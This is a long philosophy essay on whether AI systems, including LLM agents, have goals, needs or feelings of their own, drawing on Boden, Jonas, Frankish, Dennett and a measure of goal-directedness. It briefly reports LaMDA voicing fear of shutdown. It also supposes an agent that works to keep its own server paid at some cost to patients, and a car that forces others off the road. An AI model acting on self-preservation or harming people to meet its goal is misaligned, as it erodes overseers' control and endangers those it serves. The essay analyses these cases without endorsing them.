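AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, felt no satisfaction when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue at chess in 1997. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes Boden as saying that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling" and concluding that robots won't take over because they won't want to.

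Boden adds that we can always explain why a computer follows a goal by pointing to some person's goals, so its users, makers and sellers are responsible for what it does. She may be right about responsibility, but the goal could still be the computer's own. Boden herself says that people inherit many of their goals from their culture. For example, a pharmacist's goal of warning patients about warfarin is her own even if she learned it from a professor.

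Rhys Taylor (2018) attacks premise 2 in *Three rules for any article on AI*, a blog post that quotes the essay at length. He thinks that anything that propagates itself has needs like those at the bottom of Maslow's list, whether or not it wants them met. He also asks what would stop engineers from building a machine with emotions, or with something that has the same practical consequences. Boden answers that a program either works or doesn't, and that talk of its needs makes no sense, but this restates premise 2 without defending it. She still needs to explain why being alive should make the difference.

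Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support her reassurance that robots won't take over. *meh bots* (2018), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, agrees that no current computer has human motivation, but describes a hypothetical self-driving car that avoids collisions by forcing everyone else off the road. The car could do this without caring about anything.

### Why a thermostat has no purpose of its own

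The philosopher Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger, tried to explain why being alive should matter to having goals. He was replying to the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had proposed that a machine behaves purposefully when feedback guides it towards a goal, as when a homing torpedo corrects its course towards a ship.

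A thermostat is a simple feedback device that switches the heating on when the room is colder than the temperature set on the dial. Jonas distinguishes serving a purpose from having one, and on his view the thermostat only serves the householder's. If the boiler breaks, the householder gets cold, but the thermostat is unaffected. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas argues more generally that a feedback device exists whether or not it is running, while an organism exists only as long as it keeps itself going. A mouse has to take in food and air to replace what its body continually loses, so it has a stake in what happens, and its senses and muscles serve that interest.

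The enactive account of mind combines this idea with the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who defined living things by autopoiesis, or self-production. Chemical reactions inside a cell make the parts of its membrane, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals those reactions need. Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson argued that self-production makes some things good or bad for an organism. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to an organism, such as a bacterium, that must burn something to stay in one piece.

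Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone can't explain why a hungry bacterium is worse off than a well-fed one, because a cell either keeps itself going or dies. He therefore also required adaptivity, meaning that the organism detects when it is nearing the limit of what it can survive and acts before it gets there.

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by random tumbles. It compares the concentration of sugar now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often while the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards food. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that the bacteria also swim towards some chemicals they can't use and ignore some they can. So *E. coli* follows signs that went with food in its evolutionary past, much as a taste for sweetness leads people to drink diet cola. On the enactive account, swimming towards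 a useless chemical is a mistake because the bacterium needs food.

How far machines fall short depends on how strictly one takes self-maintenance. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, separates three meanings of "metabolism":

- **Dependence on energy.** Every running program has this, including the self-copying strings of code in Tom Ray's virtual world Tierra, because they vanish if someone pulls the plug.
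- **A store of energy that behaviour uses up.** Elmer and Elsie, the electric "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950, had one. They roamed the floor and broke off every so often to recharge their batteries.
- **The use of energy to build and maintain one's own body.** Organisms turn food into substances that can power any of their processes, store the surplus, make new tissue and get rid of the waste.

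Biologists normally use "metabolism" to mean bodily maintenance, and Jonas's argument requires that meaning too. Simulating metabolism isn't enough. The norns in the 1990s computer game *Creatures* had a virtual biochemistry with glucose, toxins and antibodies, and some players mourned when one died. Boden argued that the game contained no actual glucose, so no metabolism took place. But she allowed that a future artefact with an unfamiliar biochemistry might be alive. Her claim twenty years later that artefacts can't have needs is therefore more plausible for computers than for everything people might ever make.

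### Separating needs from feelings

Boden moves easily between the claim that computers have no needs and the claim that they have no feelings. In people, needs and feelings usually occur together, but not always. Someone in a room filling with carbon monoxide needs fresh air but may not feel short of breath, because the urge to breathe responds mainly to carbon dioxide. An amputee may feel an itch in a missing foot, although his survival doesn't depend on scratching it.

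The South African neuropsychologist Mark Solms gives a reason not to separate needs from feelings. In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), he argues that the most basic form of consciousness is feeling, which arises in the upper brainstem and lets an animal sense how well it is meeting its needs. He points to children born with almost no cerebral cortex, who still laugh and cry in fitting circumstances. The body regulates blood pressure without any feeling, but Solms thinks feeling comes in when an animal has to act in an uncertain situation and decide which need to put first. In his view, each need has its own felt quality because needs such as thirst and tiredness can't be measured on a single scale.

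Solms also explains aboutness as motivated seeking. A thirsty animal can't produce water itself, so it has to look for something in the world, and its state is about water because water would end the search. This explanation works well for thirst but is harder to apply to the belief that there is no largest prime number, unless curiosity counts as a need, as Solms thinks it does.

If Solms is right, nobody can learn about an LLM's feelings by asking it. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs asked GPT-3, an early LLM, about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. Its answer described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, and would have passed as a real participant's. They explain that people describe their experiences in common patterns, and a model of those patterns can reproduce the descriptions without having the experiences. They give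 the same explanation for the output in which Google's LaMDA described a deep fear of being shut down to an engineer, since the computer with this fear is a cliché, familiar from HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Durt and his colleagues argue that an LLM repeats clichés when it says it fears death. That is a good reason to give such statements no weight, but it doesn't show that an LLM feels nothing, since a system with feelings might use the same clichés. They also call the fear a projection, because non-living things can't literally die and can only break or be shut down for good. This second argument relies on Jonas's requirement, which concerns needs. The point about clichés would hold even if that requirement were wrong.

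### Whether a goal has to be felt

Marco Masi (2024), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, argues for a stricter requirement. He grants that cameras, bodies and human feedback can make a machine more competent with words, but says this doesn't explain why the words should mean anything to the machine. He argues that such meaning plausibly requires phenomenal consciousness, such as the felt pain of a toothache. One of his examples is Rubin's drawing, which people see sometimes as a vase and sometimes as two faces. Because the ink doesn't change, he concludes that a mind has to supply the meaning. The drawing does show that ink alone doesn't determine what a picture depicts. But image-recognition software could also label it first a vase and then two faces, so the example doesn't show that the interpreter has to be conscious.

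The computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri (2026), in *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, argues that machines can be motivated without feeling anything like what humans report. He suggests that an underlying brain process produces both the feeling of hunger and the search for food. The feeling may therefore accompany the search without causing it, although most people assume it is the cause. His evidence is the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons but becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. In one version of the experiment, the barrier is a ring of concentrated sugar solution that would dry the worm out, with a food-like smell coming from beyond it.

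Suri allows that the worm might have some faint experience, so the example only counts against the need for rich, humanlike feeling. Worms might also do without feelings that people depend on. Some evidence from humans supports him, however. In 2007 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues had people squeeze a handgrip for money after showing them a picture of a pound or a penny. People squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture flashed by too quickly for them to report which coin it was. How hard they tried therefore depended on a reward they weren't aware of having seen. But they were awake and presumably felt the effort, so this isn't motivation without consciousness.

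Masi is writing about meaning and Suri about action, so they can both be right unless a goal has to mean something to the system that has it. If a goal is just an outcome that behaviour is organised to bring about, the worm has the goal of reaching food. Masi could accept this and still deny that the goal means anything to the worm. The worm doesn't support dropping the requirement of needs, however, because it needs food to survive.

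*meh bots* raises a dilemma for anyone who thinks feelings are the source of motivation. If feelings cause behaviour, they belong to the natural world, and machines could in principle have them. If they don't cause behaviour, they can't be what motivates us. Suri comes close to accepting that feelings don't cause behaviour. Solms thinks they do, and has proposed building a machine that has them. In *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn’t conscious*, Philip Ball resists the inference that machines could have feelings because feelings are natural, since he thinks we can't separate what a brain does from what it is. Like Searle's remark about the simulated rainstorm, this counts against simulated feelings but doesn't rule out feelings in every machine, because a machine might have the relevant physical properties instead of simulating them.

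### Arguments from what machines lack

Boden, Jonas and Masi all name something that machines lack. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply to eight arguments of this form as part of their case that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. One is that LLMs can't have desires because they can't feel pleasure or displeasure. Another is that nothing is better or worse for an LLM, which is Jonas's objection.

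Each argument has two premises, that goals or desires require a certain feature and that LLMs lack it, and a defender of LLMs can deny either one. The requirement of pleasure is easier to deny. On many philosophical theories, to desire something is mainly to be disposed to bring it about, and people can want to finish their tax returns without expecting any pleasure. The requirement that things can go better or worse for the system is harder to reject, because it explains why a missed goal counts as a failure for the system and not only for its user.

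Cappelen and Dever also consider reversing such arguments. If desires require pleasure, and ChatGPT clearly has desires, then ChatGPT must feel pleasure. This argument is as valid as the sceptic's, so choosing between them depends on whether we are more confident that ChatGPT has desires or that it lacks pleasure. Cappelen and Dever start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT understanding a question and answering it, and argue that a system that does these things also has beliefs, desires and intentions. A sceptic could repeat Searle's reply that we also talk about thermostats this way.

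They are more convincing against the common but bad argument that an LLM has no goals because it just predicts the next word. A hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton, but nobody concludes that it is worthless. This reply doesn't answer Jonas, who identifies a feature the thermostat lacks and explains why that feature matters, rather than dismissing the thermostat as a mere mechanism.

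### Functions acquired through training

Some philosophers extend Millikan's account of function from natural selection to training. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A pattern inside a system has some effect.
2. A process keeps or strengthens the pattern because of that effect.
3. So the pattern is there because of what it does, and doing it is its function.

Training an LLM fits these steps fairly well. An algorithm measures the error in the model's output and adjusts each connection in the direction that reduces it. In symbols, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where w is the strength of a connection, L is the error and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose trainers reward a health service's model for asking people on warfarin about stomach ulcers. Whatever inside the model produces that question is then there because it produced the question during training. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*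 (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that an LLM's internal states can be about the world because of this kind of history, especially when training includes human judgements of its answers.

Critics can point out that training alters a single network, whereas natural selection works on a population whose members reproduce. Justin Garson's theory of function avoids this problem by requiring only that some things persist better than others because of what they do. Under his theory, connections in a developing brain can have functions because they compete to persist, even though they don't reproduce.

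Breeders chose which sheepdogs to breed, but few people doubt that a sheepdog itself wants to herd. Engineers' choice of what to reward likewise matters little to whether a machine has its own goals. This weakens Boden's argument that a computer's goals always come from someone else's. It doesn't show that training alone is enough to give a machine its own goals, because the dog also has needs and feelings, and its wanting may depend on them.

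Something can have a function or a need without having the other. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman has no history of selection, so on Millikan's account his heart has no function, even though he will die if it stops. An LLM does have a history of selection, but nothing in its case corresponds to dying. Anyone who is sure that Swampman wants lunch has a reason to think that goals don't require such a history.

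### Robots that look after themselves

Inman Harvey (2024), who works on artificial life, agrees with Boden that AI systems have had no motivations of their own. He attributes this to how people framed the problem, since they were building tools for humans. An engineer with a different aim could give a machine conditions of its own to maintain.

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a formula for this in 2014, in a theory of how animals learn. In a simple version, the system's drive is its distance from an ideal state, and its reward is the amount by which an action reduces the drive. Suppose a robot's battery is 6 units below the ideal and its motor is 8 units too hot:

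- drive now: √(6² + 8²) = 10
- after charging fully: √(0² + 8²) = 8, a reward of 2
- after cooling the motor: √(6² + 0²) = 6, a reward of 4

The robot learns to cool its motor first. The designer has to decide how many degrees of temperature matter as much as one unit of charge, whereas in animals this trade-off evolved. The formula also puts different needs on one scale, which suggests that a system can rank its needs without the distinct feelings that Solms describes.

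Some robots come closer to metabolism. EcoBot-III, which researchers in Bristol built around 2010, ran on microbes that digested its food, and it expelled the waste, but it didn't build or repair its own body. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that they would have bodies at risk and reasons to protect them. They thought this might lead to something like feeling.

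Readers of *meh bots* argued about a simpler machine, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charger when its battery runs low. One said this was exactly analogous to hunger. Another answered that a Roomba is only a clever arrangement of switches, and no more wants to recharge than a lamp wants to shine. But someone could describe neurons in much the same way, so that argument would also count against wants in humans and animals. Jonas has a better reply, which is that a Roomba with a flat battery is still intact and will work again next year if someone charges it, whereas an animal that starves dies.

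But a goal doesn't have to serve the system that has it. Another reader remarked that a minesweeping robot would put finding a mine far above its own survival. Similarly, a honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so the sting's success can't depend on her own survival. A defender of Jonas can say that the colony is what has to survive, or that only a creature with needs could come to defend anything. On either answer, a goal depends less directly on the needs of the individual that pursues it.

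### A thermostat, a bacterium, a robot and an LLM agent

The table applies each requirement to four systems. The robot seeks its charger, and the LLM agent books blood tests for patients on warfarin.

| System | Behaviour organised around an outcome | Function from selection or training | Must act to maintain its own body | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, the set temperature | No, only from its designer | No | Hardly anyone thinks so |
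| Bacterium | Yes, reaching richer food | Yes | Yes | Few people think so |
| Robot | Yes, a charged battery | Only if it learned to find the charger | No | Hardly anyone thinks so |
| LLM agent | Often, the task someone gave it | Plausibly | No | Disputed |

The easiest condition to check is whether a system is organised around an outcome. Someone can move the sugar, hide the charger or cancel the appointment, and see whether the system finds another way. But a thermostat also meets this condition, because it adjusts when someone opens a window. People who find it absurd that a thermostat has goals can either add a further requirement or say that goals come in degrees and a thermostat has hardly any.

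If goals require a function that came from selection or training, the thermostat doesn't qualify, but the bacterium does, and the LLM agent probably does too. Watching a system can't show whether it meets this requirement, since a trained robot and a hand-programmed one could follow the same route to the charger. A judge has to look at how the system came to be, including what its training rewarded.

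Requiring a need excludes everything on the list except the bacterium. One could test for a need by withholding whatever the system seeks and watching what happens to its body. A starved bacterium eventually falls apart, because at its normal temperature it has to keep working to stay in one piece, while the robot only stops. The robot's ability to start again doesn't set it apart, since, as Boden notes, a frozen spore may also revive after a long time.

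There is no agreed way to observe whether a machine has feelings. Masi says that outside observation can never fully capture consciousness. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig disagrees with Boden in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions*. He thinks machines might develop some form of subjectivity, but admits that nobody knows how to verify it. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton believes conscious machines already exist, while David Chalmers has suggested only that they may be possible soon. A judge who requires feelings must therefore leave many cases undecided.

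An LLM agent that had to earn the money for its own server would be harder to classify. If it ran out of money, the hosting company would switch it off, so it would have to keep acting to keep running. But a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produced, could be stored on a disk for ten years and then run as before. Whether the agent needs the money depends on whether it is the running process or the weights, and Jonas's argument was about organisms, which can't be copied to a disk. A judge doesn't have to settle that question to find out whether the agent works to keep its server paid for, and how much of the patients' interests it would give up to do so.

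## Attributing goals by how well they predict behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance lets a judge attribute goals to a system without first deciding what it needs or feels. Dennett holds that a system really has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour often enough and no simpler method predicts it as well.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applies this test to ChatGPT. He begins with Dennett's three strategies for predicting a system's behaviour. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a thermostat applies the laws of physics to its parts, for example to calculate how far a metal strip inside it bends as the room cools. This works in principle for anything, but in practice only for fairly simple systems. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thermostat works as its makers intended, and predicts that the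 heating will come on when the room gets cold. This strategy also works for organs such as the heart.

To take the intentional stance, we work out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs and what has happened to it. We then predict that it will do whatever is rational given those beliefs and desires. A thirsty animal that can see a pool should want to drink and believe there is water ahead, so we expect it to walk to the pool. If it also believes a predator is there, we expect it to stay away. We can't predict how fast it will walk or which path it will take.

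The intentional stance is most useful when the physical and design stances fail. A person playing against a chess computer can't calculate the state of its circuits, and knowing that it works as designed isn't enough to predict its next move. She has to ask whether it wants her bishop, or believes she won't trade her queen for its knight.

Dennett adds a rule of parsimony. We should take the intentional stance only when it gives us predictions that we couldn't feasibly get otherwise, and we should attribute no richer beliefs and desires than those predictions require. He thinks it may be useful to say that a thermostat wants to maintain a certain state and acts when it believes that the state is wrong. But the same thermostat would behave the same way if it were wired to a fish tank, so we shouldn't credit it with beliefs about rooms or boilers, only with the belief that "the something is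 too something". Strictly, a thermostat hardly qualifies for the intentional stance, because anyone can predict its behaviour from its design.

### Patterns in behaviour and inner causes

Frankish calls theories like Dennett's shallow. They treat a belief or desire as a pattern in what the whole system does, rather like a character trait. We can call a person conscientious because she turns up on time and checks her work, without finding a conscientious part of her brain. Gilbert Ryle and Donald Davidson held theories of this kind. Deep theories treat a belief or desire as a state inside the system that represents something and helps cause the system's behaviour. David Armstrong and David Lewis defended deep theories, and Fodor went further by arguing that these states are built out of symbols, like sentences.

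Suppose an automated health service advises every patient on warfarin against taking ibuprofen, however they phrase the question, but its engineers find nothing inside it that corresponds to patient safety. A shallow theorist can still say that it wants patients to be safe, if that assumption predicts its behaviour better than any simpler one. A deep theorist would say that it only behaves as if it wanted this.

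Under shallow theories, people can still be wrong about whether something has goals, because some explanations of behaviour are better than others. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good explanation of this kind should be accurate, make predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and make those predictions easy to work out. The claim that an apple falls because it wants to is easy to apply, but it doesn't help us predict when an apple will want to fall. The claim that a man bought coffee because he wanted some is much better, since we can predict that he won't want more after several cups but may want one tomorrow. If ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, fooled someone for an hour, that person would be mistaken to credit it with beliefs, because treating it as a table of stock replies would also predict its blunders.

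Frankish adopts a shallow theory partly because we ordinarily attribute beliefs to each other without knowing anything about brains. He also wants to give LLMs the benefit of the doubt. Shallow theories set no conditions on a system's internal structure, so an LLM that has few desires on a shallow theory is unlikely to have more on a deep one.

### Balzac's wedding and the chat game

Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that Balzac had married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. In reply to further questions, it said that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, that the bride was in Berdychiv, and that the town had emotional significance for him because he married there. Frankish also asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to see the town where he married, and ChatGPT said she should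 go to Berdychiv.

Frankish argues that we could have predicted these replies only by crediting ChatGPT with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. From the design stance, we could have predicted only that the replies would be appropriate. We could make the same prediction about an LLM trained on a language we can't read, without knowing what it would say. A database could also return the town's name, but ChatGPT adapted the fact to questions about the bride and Sally.

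Crediting a model with beliefs helps us predict what it will say after it makes a mistake. When it answers correctly, we can predict its answers just by knowing the facts, such as where Balzac was married. But in another of his trials, ChatGPT said that the wedding was in Paris. If we expected only correct answers, we would predict that it would go on to place the bride in Berdychiv, but if we credited it with a false belief, we would predict Paris. In a similar example from Lederman and Mahowald, a model claims without evidence that a professor teaches at Harvard, so we can expect it to say that the professor's office is in Cambridge. A mistake that a model sticks to is therefore quite good evidence of a belief. If the model contradicted itself whenever anyone asked about the professor, crediting it with a belief would not help us predict its answers.

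Beliefs don't lead to action without desires, so Frankish also asks what ChatGPT wants. People talk to inform, warn, comfort or persuade each other, but he sees no reason to attribute any of these aims to an LLM, since it has no needs that communication would meet. Yet we predict an LLM's behaviour well by treating it as a speaker, and it is hard to see why anything would speak without some aim.

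His solution starts from the chess computer. It doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time, so the simplest interpretation is that it just wants to play chess. He proposes that an LLM likewise just wants to play the "chat game", in which a single player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply in a way that would count as cooperative in a human conversation. By the philosopher Paul Grice's standards, a cooperative reply is suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Whoever is typing can change the rules for a session, for instance by asking for fiction, which needn't be true. An LLM learns the rules from records of human conversation instead of having them programmed in, much as a network trained on millions of chess games might play fairly well but occasionally make an illegal move.

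On this account, when the health service tells the woman not to take ibuprofen, it believes that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin and that saying so is a good move in the game. But it hasn't warned her, because it has no desire to affect what she does. Frankish concludes that LLMs are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one basic desire.

Frankish's conclusion rests mainly on parsimony rather than on the appeal to needs, since he attributes a desire to play chess to a chess computer, which has no needs either. If the desire to play the chat game already predicts everything an LLM says, there is no reason to add a desire to protect patients. He uses a similar argument against the suggestion that an LLM's goal is to predict the next word. To get any predictions from that goal, we would have to attribute very detailed beliefs about sequences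 of words, and the predictions would be no better than those we can make from the design stance.

But parsimony doesn't always favour a single desire. Suppose two LLMs are equally cooperative by Grice's standards, but one keeps returning to the risks of a drug and the other keeps complimenting the patient. A shared desire to play the chat game doesn't predict this difference, but a desire to warn in one and a desire to flatter in the other would. Frankish could say that each model plays by its own house rules, but with enough of these rules, "the chat game" would just be another name for a list of desires.

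### Whether words need an intention behind them

If LLMs don't want to communicate, their words may not mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a short argument for this conclusion:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions.
2. LLMs can't have those intentions.
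3. So what LLMs produce has no literal meaning.

In their main example for the first premise, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge her statement false, so "bat" must have meant the animal, as she intended. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that a thought about the animal led her to say the word.

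The second premise rests on how LLMs process text. Software first splits the text into short chunks and gives each a vector, a list of numbers like those in Wright's map of animals. The chunk "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or baseball, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that nothing in the model determines which kind of bat it means. They add that training only teaches the model to predict chunks of text, so any implicit beliefs it might have are about which chunks tend to occur together.

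However, the claim about vectors is true only of the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that an LLM then revises each vector many times based on the preceding words. By the later layers, the vector for "bat" in a sentence about a cave can differ from the one in a sentence about baseball. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors can be interpreted in many ways. The same is true of the activity in Sita's brain, so they would have to show that LLMs lack whatever determines the correct interpretation in her case.

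Lederman and Mahowald observe that LLM text appears to be meaningful. They first defend the idea that LLMs are like photocopiers or libraries, which pass on meanings that people supplied. A photocopied page about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare even if the wind blew the original into the copier. They argue that an LLM's sentences can get their meaning from people even when nobody has written them before, because both the words and the patterns for combining them intelligibly come from human text.

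New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre. If the name is new, no earlier text can have made it refer to him. They also describe a task in which an LLM draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which didn't exist before the LLM drew them.

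On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a person could have supplied the intention instead of the LLM, and find problems with every candidate:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** Models that never had this training also produce text that appears meaningful.
- **The model's creators.** Two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's copy produced meaningful names.
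- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A random text generator could produce the same prompt by chance.
- **The reader.** If a frog's croak before rain happened to sound like "rain", people could use it to forecast the weather, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

They conclude that new names are some evidence that LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least on a shallow theory. They don't infer that LLMs are conscious or especially intelligent, and note that many theories credit fish with beliefs and desires, yet few people fear superintelligent fish.

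Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell the sentence about the bat, Sita would read it as a sentence, though the ant hadn't said anything. They call this "ersatz meaning" and think it explains how people can learn from LLMs. But the ant's trail is an accident, whereas we can predict GPT-4's answers by assuming that it uses "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre. If someone asked it where Marion Starlight was born, it would very probably give Robespierre's birthplace.

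They also argue that LLMs respond only to statistics. If the people who wrote the training data had used the same sentences to mean something else, the LLM would have turned out the same. That is probably true, but a photocopier would also make the same marks whatever the author meant, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful.

The two pairs disagree partly because Hattiangadi and Schoubye look for intentions in how the model works, while Lederman and Mahowald ask whether assuming an intention explains what the model does. Neither answer does much to settle what the health service wants. Using a new name for Robespierre could be another move in the chat game, so Frankish could accept the evidence from new names and still attribute only one basic desire to the model. Even if LLM text is meaningless, the woman can still learn from it that she should avoid ibuprofen.

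### Agents that act on what they write

Frankish admits that if we considered only what people say, we might interpret them as playing the chat game too. We credit them with more desires because their talk is connected with the rest of their behaviour. Someone who says that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin may also put a packet of ibuprofen back on the shelf. Frankish was writing about chatbots that exchanged text with a user. By 2026, many LLMs work as agents with access to files, web browsers and other tools, so there is more behaviour to explain.

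Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a request into smaller tasks, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Such agents often write a list of steps and then follow it. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to say that a coding agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to satisfy the user's request and an intention to carry out its plan. These agents also weaken a contrast that Frankish draws between people and LLMs. He compares people who act on their own reasoning to a general who plays a war game to decide where to send his troops, and says that LLMs never put their moves to any further use. But an agent that carries out its own written plan seems to use what it wrote to guide what it does next.

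Suppose the agent that books blood tests for patients on warfarin finds that a clinic's website is down. If we assume it wants the patient to have a test, we can predict that it will email the clinic or try a different one, and that it will stop once it has an appointment. We couldn't predict this by assuming it wants to play the chat game, because replying that the website is down would also be cooperative.

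Frankish could extend the game so that commands count as moves, and say that the agent wants only to follow its instructions. He already allows for smaller desires that serve the main one. But we would then predict most of the agent's behaviour from the smaller desires, such as the desire to get this patient tested by Friday. An employee who wanted only to do her job would also have many such desires in a day, and it would be odd to call her conatively bankrupt. We also couldn't use the extended game to predict anything that an agent did against its instructions. His verdict is therefore much more plausible for the chatbots of 2024 than for the agents of 2025 and 2026.

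Even if attributing goals to an agent predicts its behaviour well, the agent may not have desires in a full sense. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that LLMs represent the world, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. Some of it comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder, and GPT-4 tended to ask for less as responder if it had previously been the proposer. This might be strategic thinking that draws on experience, or it might just show that earlier text in a conversation influences what an LLM writes next.

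They raise three doubts about agents. The first is that users set an agent's goals, but as the earlier case of the pharmacist suggests, a goal can come from someone else and still be one's own. The second is that an agent starts each session with no memory of the last. But a person with severe amnesia can still want lunch, so this mainly limits how long an agent's desires last, and an agent that kept notes between sessions could avoid the problem. The third doubt, which they take from Raphaël Millière, is more serious. Several things shape an agent's behaviour at once, including its original training, later fine-tuning, the operator's instructions and the user's request, and these may have no clear order of priority. The agent's apparent goals could then be a mix of competing tendencies.

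Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change an LLM's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the LLM as pursuing a single goal. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent in a chess conversation wants to win at chess and has no interest in the poetry that another agent is writing. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the differences, and that an LLM that contradicts itself is lying rather than lacking beliefs. The second reply is risky because if every inconsistency counts as a lie, no behaviour could count against the goal, and the goal would no longer predict anything.

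In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) says that a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals. He treats this as equivalent to the system robustly adapting its behaviour to achieve coherent goals across a range of general environments. But the two seem to differ for a chess computer, since it is very useful to describe it as wanting to win, yet it can't adapt to anything except chess. The second definition requires evidence from many different situations. A judge who uses only the first will find agents almost everywhere.

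### Scoring a goal against chance

In all these arguments, people have to judge whether a goal predicts behaviour well enough. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. It defines a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming the system pursues that outcome predicts its choices better than random guessing does.

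Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One hides a reward, whose position changes at random, and the agent gets some clue about where it is. The agent picks the rewarded door 90% of the time. We can measure how bad a prediction is in bits. If we gave probability p to what happened, the penalty is log₂(1/p), so confident mistakes get large penalties.

- **Guessing at random.** We give each door a probability of 50%, and every choice costs log₂(2) = 1 bit.
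- **Assuming that the agent wants the reward.** We give the rewarded door a probability of 90%. When the agent picks it, the cost is log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.152 bits. When it picks the other door, the cost is log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits.
- **The gain.** 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per choice.

Knowing the goal isn't enough to predict a 90% success rate, because an agent can want something and be bad at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence and use the one that predicts behaviour best. For each level, they assume that behaviour is otherwise as random as possible, so that they assume nothing else about the agent. In a single choice, the probability of an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the value of the option and β represents competence. If the reward is worth +1 and the empty door −1, an agent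 with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β ≈ 1.1 picks the reward 90% of the time. If we overestimated the agent and predicted the reward with 99% confidence, each mistake would have a log loss of about 6.6 bits, and the gain would fall to about 0.32 bits.

| How often the agent picks the reward | Cost per choice if we assume the goal | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
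| 80% | 0.722 bits | 0.278 bits |
| 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |

The agent in the last row avoids the reward 90% of the time, but it gets the same score as one that seeks it 90% of the time because its behaviour is just as predictable. An agent that reliably kept patients from getting blood tests would therefore score as high as one that reliably booked them. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we can fix this by putting a minus sign on the score of any agent that does worse than chance.

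They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards the cliff. As they made the agent act more randomly, its score fell towards zero. In a second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. Its score for reaching the goal fell because more ways of behaving would have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

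### Why a simple device can score well

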